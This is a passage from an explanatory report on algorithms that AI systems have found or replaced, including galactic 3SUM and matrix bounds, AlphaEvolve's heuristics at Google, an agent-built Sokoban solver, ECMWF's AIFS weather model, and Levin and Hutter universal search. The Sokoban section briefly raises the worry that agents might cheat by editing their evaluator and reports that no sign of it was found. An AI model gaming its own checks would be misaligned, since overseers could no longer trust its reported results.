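| Integer multiplication | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.0016) |
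| Fourier transform | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.001) |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371177 | n^2.25 | no change |

For integer multiplication, the reduction in the exponent grew about 10⁵²-fold within days. The underlying idea therefore allowed a much larger reduction than a figure like 10⁻⁵⁵ suggested. That figure was probably so small because of choices that kept the first proof manageable.

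### What the new algorithms would save

3SUM shows that a lower exponent can make little practical difference. If we ignore constant factors and assume that the old method takes exactly n² steps and Claude's takes exactly n^1.9992, the new algorithm reduces the work by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that factor is about 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the old method would take about 32 years, and the new one would finish six months sooner. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

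Even the modest improvements that people made before 2026 look better than a factor of n^0.0008 at any practical size. For a billion numbers, a factor of log₂ n is about 30, and n^0.0008 does not exceed log₂ n until n is around 10^5300.

The later exponent of 1.962 increases the saving to n^0.038, which reaches a factor of two at about 84 million numbers. On the same machine, the old method would take 82 days and the new one 41. A list that long is feasible, so the new algorithm would be useful if the two methods had equal constants.

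However, the constants are unlikely to be equal. The textbook method does little more at each step than add numbers and move a pointer, while the new ones rely on layers of hashing and recursion. If the new algorithm's constant were ten times as large, it would not match the textbook method's speed until the list had about 2 × 10²⁶ numbers. The bound of N²/D^0.063 for the club problem inside Claude's algorithm also applies only at large sizes, when N is at least D¹⁸. With ten clubs, each side must have at least 10¹⁸ people, and even then the factor D^0.063 is only about 1.16.

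The satisfiability result is even further from practical use. If the hidden constant in its exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a formula with a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000, and no computer could finish 2^967,000 steps either. The exponent would drop to half the number of variables only when the formula had 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

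The new algorithm may even be identical to the old one on any formula that anyone could write down. The computer scientist Recht (2026) writes in *Galactus the Devourer* that it runs exhaustive search whenever the formula has fewer than 10^(10²⁵) variables. Recht got this figure by asking ChatGPT about OpenAI's paper, so it is less reliable than the running time itself. The threshold may also be as loose as the first exponent for integer multiplication was. But the calculation with a constant of 1 already rules out any useful saving in practice, whatever the threshold is.

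Recht's wider complaint is that computer scientists came to measure progress by solving puzzles about how running time grows with input size, and lost sight of the computations that people needed to do. In 1965 Jack Edmonds needed a word for the efficiency of an algorithm that pairs up the points of a network. He called an algorithm "good" if a reasonable function of the input size limits its running time at every size. Later researchers turned this into a rule that polynomial time is good and exponential time is bad. Edmonds had warned against a rigid criterion, citing the simplex method, a way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, which people valued although nobody knew how good it was by his definition.

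The evaluation company Vals AI reports that ten Claude agents found C-HD, an algorithm for finding the shortest paths from a single starting point. According to the company, C-HD beats the theoretical time bound of Dijkstra's algorithm on some sparse networks but ran 1.4 to 2.8 times slower than Dijkstra's in tests. The 2025 algorithm by Duan and colleagues, the first to beat that bound, was three to four times slower than Dijkstra's when Castro and colleagues tested it. C-HD may therefore be closer to practical use, though the ratios come from different tests and are hard to compare.

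Records that people set have the same weakness. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, a follow-up by Duan, Mao and colleagues, lowered the bound for sparse networks from O(m log^(2/3) n) to O(m √(log n log log n)), where n is the number of points and m the number of links. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when the network has more than about 10²⁹⁶ points. For the US road network, which has 23 million, it is about a quarter larger than the old one. Theorists have long judged algorithms by how their running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, and this has produced galactic algorithms, which are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. AI systems that aim to improve the same bounds produce more of them.

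### Why a slow algorithm can still matter

One reply to this is that first versions get simplified. The original explanation of Claude's matrix routine takes about 18 pages. Karingula and Lovett, working with swarms of AI agents, soon cut it to seven. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) then solved 3SUM in about five pages, without matrix multiplication, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*.

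Their method treats numbers as sets. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. They have no 1 in the same place, so adding them involves no carrying, and the sum, 111, combines their 1s. For pairs like this, checking whether two numbers add up to a third becomes checking whether two sets combine into a third. Most pairs do overlap, so the algorithm scrambles all the numbers at random, and repeats this enough times that a matching pair will very probably turn up without an overlap. To check the sets, it fills in a table for the small sets in advance, then for each target extends the table only to sets contained in that target. Like Claude's algorithm, it saves work by not computing results that aren't needed.

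Shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make the program faster. Pass's matrix algorithm is explicit and self-contained, but it is still galactic, meaning that it would be faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Simplification does produce algorithms that programmers could realistically write and then tune. Tuning can matter a great deal, because the input size at which a new algorithm overtakes the old one is as sensitive to constant factors here as it is for the 2025 shortest-path algorithm. But nobody has yet shown a large cut in the constant factors of any of the 2026 results.

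The other reply is that a new idea can be valuable before it makes anything faster. Chan and colleagues give the example of k-SUM, the problem of deciding whether any k numbers in a list add up to zero, which had its own hardness hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed the hypothesis as open for larger k because their matrix approach did not seem to extend to it. The approach with sets did extend, and it refuted the hypothesis for every odd k as a by-product of an attempt to make 3SUM easier to understand.

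The hypotheses had also influenced which problems researchers worked on. Anyone who wanted a much faster algorithm for tree edit distance knew that it would have to overturn the APSP hypothesis, which was a good reason to work on something else. That reason no longer applies. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the result a great success for their field, because the reductions that once spread evidence that problems were hard now spread every new speed-up. There is also room for a large speed-up. A 3SUM algorithm with exponent 1.5, the limit in Gasarch's new conjecture, would overtake the textbook method at a million numbers even if its constant were 1,000 times as large.

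Other researchers can build on an idea only if someone explains it. An AI system produced the 3SUM algorithm with exponent 1.962, and Lean has verified its proof. Chan and colleagues looked at the algorithm and thought it also seemed to treat numbers as sets, but they found no human-written account of how it works.

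## Which algorithms in daily use have AI systems already replaced?

AI systems have already replaced some of the algorithms computers run every day, but few of these are textbook classics like Dijkstra's. Most are heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give good answers but aren't proven to give the best ones. For example, a data centre needs a heuristic to decide which machine should run the next job.

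AI systems have replaced algorithms in two ways. In program search, an AI model writes a better program and people run it in place of the old one. In other cases, people train a neural network on past examples until it can do a calculation that a hand-written program used to do. Weather forecasting is the best-documented example of the second.

### How AlphaEvolve works

In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system found slightly faster routines for sorting three to five items, and the maintainers of a widely used standard C++ library adopted them. AlphaDev learned by trial and error to build programs out of single processor instructions. Larger sorts call these short routines many times, so small savings add up. Sorting time still grows with the number of items at the same rate, which was already the best possible for comparison-based sorting.

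AlphaDev handled very short programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its method, which runs as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, the automatic test that scores each version. The starting program can be very crude.
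2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model proposes edits. Each one gives a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new version through the evaluator. Easy tests can come first, so that bad versions fail cheaply.
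5. Promising versions go into the database with their scores, and the process repeats from step 2.

The database keeps a variety of good programs. If it kept only the highest scorer, every new version would be a variation on one idea, and the search could get stuck.

The search adds a lot to what the language model can do alone. Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier improvements. The results were clearly worse on both mathematical problems in this test.

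### What Google put into service

Google's data centres run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still free, and those cores are then stranded, because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve found a new formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The formula ranks machine A higher. The job would leave machine B with 18 free cores but only 2 gigabytes of free memory.

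AlphaEvolve developed this formula from the one Google was already using. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and engineers then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After Google introduced it across all its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The formula had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

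Google could also have used a neural network trained by trial and error, but it preferred the formula, which performed better and which engineers could read, debug and predict.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program for a particular chip, used in training Google's Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. Experts had written a heuristic to choose the tile size. AlphaEvolve found a heuristic that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected from users. The other half served to test whether the gain carried over to new shapes.

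The new heuristic changes only how the kernel divides up the work, not the arithmetic, so the growth rate stays the same. It still saves Google time on every training run, whereas OpenAI's much lower exponent for matrix multiplication does not.

Two other results are weaker evidence of replacement. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and Google built the change into an upcoming version. But software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, 32% faster for one model on one type of hardware. Human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every input, but Novikov and colleagues do not report that Google put it into production.

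A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses, some of them outside the company:

| Where | What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | Rules for reorganising stored data | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Google's caches | Rules for which data to discard | Two days of work in place of months |
| Gene sequencing | A model that corrects reading errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
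| Power grids | A trained model that plans power flow | Workable plans in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Google's quantum processor | Circuits for simulating molecules | Errors 10 times lower |
| Klarna, a payments company | Training of a large AI model | Twice as fast |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | Routes | 10.4% more efficient |

Several of these entries are improvements to trained models, so they didn't replace a hand-written algorithm. The Spanner and cache rules are closer to the scheduling formula, because each is a new heuristic that replaced an older one. The announcement gives little detail about how the gains were measured. FM Logistic, for instance, saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the routes total roughly 145,000 kilometres a year, or 400 a day, which is a small operation.

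### Davis's criticism

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) was sceptical about much of the early publicity. He accepted that the efficiency gains at Google seemed impressive, as did the fall in the number of programs the search had to try, from millions in FunSearch, the previous system, to thousands. But he doubted the importance of the result that got the most attention, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

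AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which have two parts, and multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications. For matrices of ordinary numbers, the method takes between 50 and 144 multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 involve complex numbers, which is more than Strassen's method takes. If a program applied the new method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, the exponent would be about 2.79, slightly below Strassen's but far above the record at the time. This criticism has held up well, and OpenAI's new bound has since further weakened the theoretical case for the 48-multiplication method.

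Many more useful tasks turned out to suit AlphaEvolve than Davis expected. In June 2025 Davis saw "zero evidence and little reason to expect" that it would help with science outside mathematics, and called its range of problems remarkably narrow. By May 2026 Google DeepMind was reporting gains in gene sequencing and quantum computing. Davis was partly right about the narrowness, because all these tasks still needed a program to improve and an automatic way to score it.

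Davis also questioned whether the mathematical discoveries mattered to mathematicians. A later result is at least relevant to theorists. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Computer scientists had already proved that guaranteeing 98.83% of the best possible number is NP-hard, so they expect no efficient algorithm to do it. Using a small network that AlphaEvolve designed, Nagda and colleagues proved that guaranteeing 98.7% is also NP-hard. The improvement is modest, and it makes no algorithm faster because it concerns what algorithms cannot do.

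Checking each candidate network by brute force slowed the search. AlphaEvolve wrote a checking program that was 10,000 times faster, and the researchers used it in place of brute force while they searched. They still checked the final networks with the brute-force program, because its simplicity made them more certain of the answer.

Davis also asked Google to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had failed to find an improvement, along with the human time and computing power each attempt took, but the 2026 announcement lists only successes. Without the failures, it is impossible to estimate how often a company that tries AlphaEvolve on its own software would find something better.

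### A Sokoban solver with its costs

A much smaller project provides more of the information Davis wanted. In November 2026 the programmer Andrew Healey released a program that solves Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. Sokoban is at least as hard as satisfiability, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every level quickly. A solver's performance depends on how well its heuristics avoid useless positions.

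Healey (2026), in *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, compares the new program, Soksolv, with Festival, the leading earlier solver, on the same hardware. *Festival* is the work of Yaron Shoham and uses a search method that dates from 2020. With ten minutes per level, the results were:

| Benchmark | Levels | Soksolv's lead over Festival |
|---|---|---|
| Large Test Suite | 3,272 | 10 levels |
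| Open Test Suite | 10,043 | 18 levels |

The lead is 0.3% of the levels in the first suite and 0.2% in the second. Soksolv was also about 3.2 times as fast in total on levels that other solvers could solve. It solved 24 levels that no program had solved before, a more modest gain than the one in speed, since Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Open Test Suite* (2025) listed 323 levels that none of the four solvers it compared in March 2025 could solve.

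Healey wrote none of the code. A single Claude session ran for 14 days and delegated work to about 430 other AI agents. This would have cost around $3,500 at standard prices, but Healey used a $100 subscription. Experiments and benchmark runs took another 15,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to running an eight-core computer for 11 weeks.

Healey contributed the goal and the rules. The agents started from a plain brute-force search and tested one idea at a time against the best version so far. They could not use machine learning, read rival solvers' code or store solutions to particular levels. They also could not edit the evaluator, which replayed every solution move by move. Healey worried that they would cheat but found no sign of it.

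Many of the improvements came from ignoring differences that don't matter. Walking moves no boxes, so the program searches only over pushes. It treats two positions as one if the boxes are on the same squares and the worker can reach the same area. It also drops any position where a box can no longer reach a marked square, such as when a box is stuck in an unmarked corner.

A faulty rule for dropping positions would make a solvable level look impossible. Before accepting such a rule, the agents ran it on 2,632 known solutions and rejected it if it would have cut off any of them. This test caught two faulty rules but could not prove the others correct. A mistake in one of those could only make Soksolv miss a solution, and the evaluator would still reject any wrong solution.

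### Weather forecasting with trained models

AlphaEvolve and Healey's agents produced ordinary programs that people can read. In weather forecasting, a trained model now does the calculation itself. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run such a model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

The physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), represents the atmosphere as a grid with points 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. Starting from the current state of the air, it solves equations of motion to work out the state a short time later, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so the model uses approximate formulas for their effects on temperature, moisture and winds. ECMWF also runs 51 slightly different forecasts at once to show the range of possible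 outcomes. By its count, these contain 452 billion values at any moment in the simulation.

The trained model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), forecasts the weather without solving equations of motion. According to Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, its neural network calculates the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. It then uses its own output as the next input. Forty such steps give a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip.

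The network first learned to predict the weather six hours ahead, using records from 1979 to 2022, by reducing its average squared error. It was then trained on forecasts of up to three days, which it built from its own earlier predictions. The two stages together took about three days on a supercomputer. The records came from combining observations with a physics-based model, so the network learned largely from the output of the kind of system it competes with.

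By May 2026 the trained model, the AIFS, was more accurate than the IFS on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS's for most variables, in forecasts of up to 15 days. Rain forecasts improved by up to a day of lead time, so a six-day forecast from the AIFS can be about as good as a five-day forecast from the IFS. The AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better, though it tends to underestimate their strength.

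When the version of the AI model that makes 51 forecasts went into service, ECMWF (2025) said that it was over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy. Part of that saving comes from its coarser grid. With points 31 km apart instead of 9, the grid has roughly a twelfth as many points on each level. The AI model still has lower errors, despite the much coarser grid.

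The trained model has weaknesses that a physics-based one would not have. An early version often predicted negative rainfall and sometimes predicted more rain from convection, the rising of warm air, than in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both problems by adding simple rules to the network's last layer. One rule changes negative amounts to zero. Another makes the network predict convective rain as a fraction of the total, so convective rain can never exceed the total. These rules also improved the rain forecasts, because the network no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days.

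A subtler problem is that networks trained on squared error learn to blur their forecasts, which is one likely reason they underestimate extremes. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that names one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 10 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 200, so its average is 100. A forecast of 5 mm for each town is always wrong, but its total squared error is only 50, so training favors it.

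Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that reducing the blurring in the second version of ECMWF's single-forecast model slightly lowered its accuracy by the standard measures, but they considered the new version more useful. The version that makes 51 forecasts largely avoids blurring because it is trained with a different measure. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that this measure scores a group of forecasts together, so each one can show a definite outcome.

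### Which parts of the old forecasting system still run

Despite these results, ECMWF still runs and develops its physics-based model, the IFS, which it needs for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere, oceans and ice. On 12 May 2026, it upgraded both the IFS and the AIFS (ECMWF, 2026). It also stopped running several experimental AI models from other organisations.

The trained AIFS also depends on the old system, because it starts from a complete estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that the IFS helps produce. Weather stations, satellites and aircraft measure the atmosphere only in some places and at some times. ECMWF fills in the rest with a procedure called data assimilation, which combines the latest observations with a short forecast from the IFS.

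The May 2026 upgrade showed how strong this dependence is. It improved the way the IFS handles oceans and sea ice, which changed the estimates the IFS produced. In tests, the first version of the AIFS performed noticeably worse with the new estimates as input. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The engineers retrained it on several months of data from the new system, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Some of the loss remained in the Arctic, probably because the new data included little winter sea ice.

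ECMWF is also testing a trained model that would not need the IFS. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a prototype that trains only on observations and processes the latest 30 hours of them before making a forecast. It has run every day in real time, with forecasts ready within minutes of the latest observations. If it became as accurate as the present system, data assimilation could become obsolete too. For now, it uses only a limited subset of the available observations.

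Trained models are also starting to produce longer forecasts. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the physics-based forecasts from the second week onwards. Judged by accuracy and cost on the forecasts people need, the IFS is already obsolete for most medium-range variables, but people still use it.

### Protein structures

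Trained models have gone further in predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. Earlier programs searched for a low-energy fold or assembled one from fragments of known proteins, and they often failed when no similar protein was known. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 clearly beat them in a contest that used unpublished structures. Its accuracy was close to that of laboratory measurements for many proteins, and it soon became the usual first choice.

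As in weather forecasting, older algorithms still prepare the input. AlphaFold 2 replaced the folding step, but it relies on conventional search programs to find related sequences in large databases. It compares these sequences to infer which parts of the protein lie close together.

### What the replaced algorithms had in common

Program search succeeded where a computer could score candidate programs thousands of times without human judgement. Google used a simulator to score scheduling programs and timed the candidates for its kernel, and Healey used a program that replayed moves. The trained models instead needed a large archive of correct or nearly correct answers. Meteorologists had more than forty years of global weather records, and biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and depositing them in a public archive.

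Claude's 3SUM algorithm also passed an automatic check, but Lean verified only the proof, not the speed on a real machine. Google's evaluator timed code on the chips that would run it, so a program with an enormous constant factor would have scored badly. This difference largely explains why a 23% gain reached production within months while far more impressive theorems have not.

In the successful cases, a bad answer could also do only limited harm. Borg used the new formula to rank machines only after checking that each one could run the job, and the kernel's new tile sizes could not change the result of a multiplication. ECMWF has no comparable guarantee for a neural network's forecast, which is one good reason to keep running the physics-based model alongside it.

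However, a score on real workloads measures performance only on the cases tested. Google's scheduling formula suits the mix of jobs in Google's data centres, but a company with different jobs might do better with its old rule. Dijkstra's algorithm, by contrast, finds the shortest route in any road network.

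## Could one general system make separate algorithms unnecessary?

Google's scheduling formula and ECMWF's weather model each do one job. A general system that handled every problem would remove the need for separate algorithms. For problems whose answers are easy to check, a general method has existed since 1973. Its running time grows no faster than that of the best specialised program, but its constant factor is so large that nobody can use it.

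### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin designed his search method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how Levin's search runs every possible program at once, by switching between them, and checks each output until it finds a correct answer.

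There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal shares of the computer's time. A program of L bits gets a share of 2^(−L), and each extra bit halves the share. This share equals the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the chances for all programs add up to at most 1, and so do the shares.

Now suppose the best program for a problem has L bits and needs T steps, including the check of its answer. With its share of the time, it completes those T steps once the whole search has taken

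T ÷ 2^(−L) = 2^L × T

steps. The factor 2^L depends only on the length of the program and stays the same however large the input gets. Levin's search therefore matches the best program up to a constant factor.

For a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, that factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301. If the program needed a millisecond's thousandth part, or 10^-6 seconds, Levin's search could take up to 10^295 seconds under the guarantee, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The search might finish sooner if a shorter program also solves the problem, because a 100-bit program gets 2^900 times as much time as a 1,000-bit one. On any realistic input, the first answer would probably come from a short, crude program, such as one that tries every possibility.

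Levin's search is an extreme example of a galactic algorithm. On logical formulas that have a solution, its running time already grows no faster than that of any satisfiability algorithm that people or AI systems will ever write, yet it has not replaced any existing one.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's search is no help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is matrix multiplication, where the obvious check is to multiply the matrices again. Hutter's algorithm gets around this by looking for proofs. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, which can be a slow program, and divides the computer's time between three processes:

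- 10% goes to listing all possible proofs, and picking out those that prove that some program always gives the specified answer within some time bound.
- 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the input at hand.
- 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far. It runs for one step, then from the start again for two, then four, then eight, until it finishes.

For every program that has such a proof, the total time is at most

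5 × (the program's time bound) + d × (the time to calculate that bound) + c

where c and d do not depend on the input. The 5 comes from the doubling. The round in which the program finishes can be twice as long as necessary, and the earlier rounds together add about as much again, which makes four times the bound. Because this process gets only 80% of the time, the total is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 times the bound.

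The constants make the method impractical, even though the factor of 5 is small. The term c covers the search for the proof, and it at least doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 10,000 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, c is well over 10^3000 steps. A computer could store the proofs it found to avoid repeating the search, but no computer could finish a search that long in the first place.

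Matrix multiplication shows that the guarantee is of little practical use. With enough time, Hutter's algorithm would find the methods whose existence OpenAI proved in 2026. Its exponent has therefore been arbitrarily close to 2.25 since 2002, but nobody knew this before the proof or could have used it.

Hutter suggests that a better theorem prover could reduce the constants, and knowledge from earlier problems could reduce Levin's factor. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of learning, observed that experience shortens the description of a useful program because the program can reuse familiar parts. Every bit that experience supplies halves the search. If it supplied 980 of the 1,000 bits, the factor would fall from 10^301 to about a million. Achille and Soatto (2025) build on this observation in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They prove that the largest possible speed-up from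 training corresponds to the information that the training data share with the solution. Their theorem concerns an ideal learner on problems with checkable answers, so it does not show how close real models come to that speed-up.

Program search follows the same outline as Levin's search, except that a language model proposes likely programs, which is why AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of candidates. All these methods still find a specialised program and run it. So does the Gödel machine, a proposed system that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is worthwhile.

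### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Hutter's guarantee appears to contradict computer scientist Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, which states that some problems have no fastest algorithm. For any program that solves such a problem in time T, another solves it in about the logarithm of T on all large enough inputs. The same is true of that faster program, and so on without end.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, prove that some problems have no fastest program by constructing such a problem. They go through a list of all programs and choose the problem's answers so that any program that finishes too quickly gets one wrong. Programs further down the list can run faster before this rule excludes them. Computing the answers means simulating the programs on the list, and the early ones take the most computation to simulate. A new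 program can skip that work for the first hundred programs, for example, by storing a table of what happened to them. A program with a table for the first thousand is faster still, and the table can always be made longer.

One consequence is that a slow computer can beat a fast one on some problems. Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine a machine that performs one operation every hundred years. Whatever program the fastest machine runs for one of these problems, some program on the slow machine finishes first on all large enough inputs.

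Blum's theorem has little bearing on the algorithms that people use. The problems in the proof are artificial, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft also prove that many other problems have no such speed-up. When the speed-ups are large, no procedure can generate the whole series of faster programs, so a superintelligence could not work through it systematically. Problems with quickly checkable answers have no such series, apart from speed-ups that save less time than the check takes, because Levin's search runs within a constant factor of the time of any program that solves them. Hutter avoids contradicting Blum's theorem by counting only programs that have a proof of correctness and a proven time bound.

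### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

A different theorem seems to rule out general methods. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied methods that search for the best of many candidates by trying and scoring them one at a time. They proved that all such methods perform equally well on average. Hill climbing, which moves to the best-scoring neighbouring candidate, does no better on average than a method that moves to the worst.

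The result depends on an average that gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. The sets of candidates and possible scores are both finite. Wolpert and Macready judge a method only by the scores it has obtained after trying a given number of different candidates, and they ignore computing time.

Suppose three delivery routes, A, B and C, are each either good or bad, which gives eight possible cases. If a dispatcher tries A and finds that it is good, four cases remain, and B is good in two of them. The dispatcher has learned nothing about B or C, so no strategy for choosing the next route can be better than any other.

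Real routes are different, because two routes that share most of their roads have similar lengths. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that, for a set of equally likely problems, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the lengths of all routes through a city would produce lengths that no real city could have.

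Most of the cases in Wolpert and Macready's average are pure noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the same point about the version of the theorem for learning from examples in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The chance that a program could shorten random data by even 100 bits is below one in 10^29, whereas real datasets compress easily. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to a neural network designed for photographs. They proved that the network would still predict new cases better than guessing. Evidently, structure that helps in one field can also help in very different ones.

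In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert agrees that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a description of the world, but he does not think this settles the matter. The fact that real problems have structure does not justify any particular method, because a method has to suit the specific structure they have.

A general preference for simplicity helps only a little. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced the equal weighting of problems with one that favours problems a short program could generate. Some methods then do better than others on average, but under weak assumptions no method that a computer can run does much better than random search. A general system would therefore need detailed knowledge of the problems people have, which training data can provide.

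The theorem also covers only methods that learn about a problem by trying candidates. Dijkstra's algorithm reads the network itself, and a system that writes a program from a description of the problem also has information besides candidates' scores. The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore a good argument against using one fixed search method for everything, but not against a general system that chooses or writes a method for each problem.

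### The bitter lesson

The best-known practical argument for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Building researchers' own knowledge of a field into a program brings quick gains, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake such programs. For example, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.

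This claim is about hand-built knowledge in AI systems. It does not imply that algorithms disappear, since search and learning are algorithms that people designed. It also does not apply to problems like sorting, where extra computing power does not make merge sort any less suitable.

Even in chess, more computing power is not enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, and that breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, using rules or learned estimates to narrow the possibilities. The lesson is therefore more convincing about where such shortcuts should come from than about whether a system needs them.

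*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's argument but distinguishes knowledge of a field from specialisation in it. As computing power grows, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system still works better if it specialises in proteins.

*SimpleEvol* (2026) applies the lesson to AI systems that write heuristics. It suggests that elaborate hand-made rules for managing the search do not reliably improve results, and that a simpler set-up lets better language models produce better heuristics. If so, better models would make those rules obsolete, but they would still produce a specialised heuristic for each problem.

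### What a direct answer costs

A general model could also work out each answer itself instead of using a program. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter (a learned number used for that token). A model with 10¹¹ active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, even when the task is to add two numbers, which an ordinary processor does in a single instruction.

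The gap remains large for harder tasks. Achille and Soatto show a language model finding the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. The model uses the fact that any whole-number solution must divide 120, tries a few candidates, finds that 2 works, and factors the rest to get 5. If that takes 500 tokens, it uses 10¹⁴ operations. A simple program could test all 32 candidates with five operations each, or 160 in total.

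In tests by Castro and colleagues, Dijkstra's algorithm took about 4 seconds on the US road network, which has 23 million points. At a billion steps a second, that is 4 × 10⁹ steps. A model would need more than 10¹⁸ operations just to read the network, even at one token per point.

| Task | Specialised program | Model working in text |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 1 | at least 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Solve the cubic equation | about 160 | about 10¹⁴ |
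| Find shortest routes on US roads | about 4 × 10⁹ | over 4 × 10¹⁸ |

These are rough counts of operations. AI chips perform many operations in parallel, so the gap in time is smaller, but each operation still uses energy.

Cheaper AI would not close the gap soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, with about threefold coming from better software. The rest comes from better hardware, which can also make ordinary programs cheaper. From software gains alone, at threefold a year, the model would need about 24 years to match the processor on addition. By then it would use one operation per sum, so it would have become an adding program.

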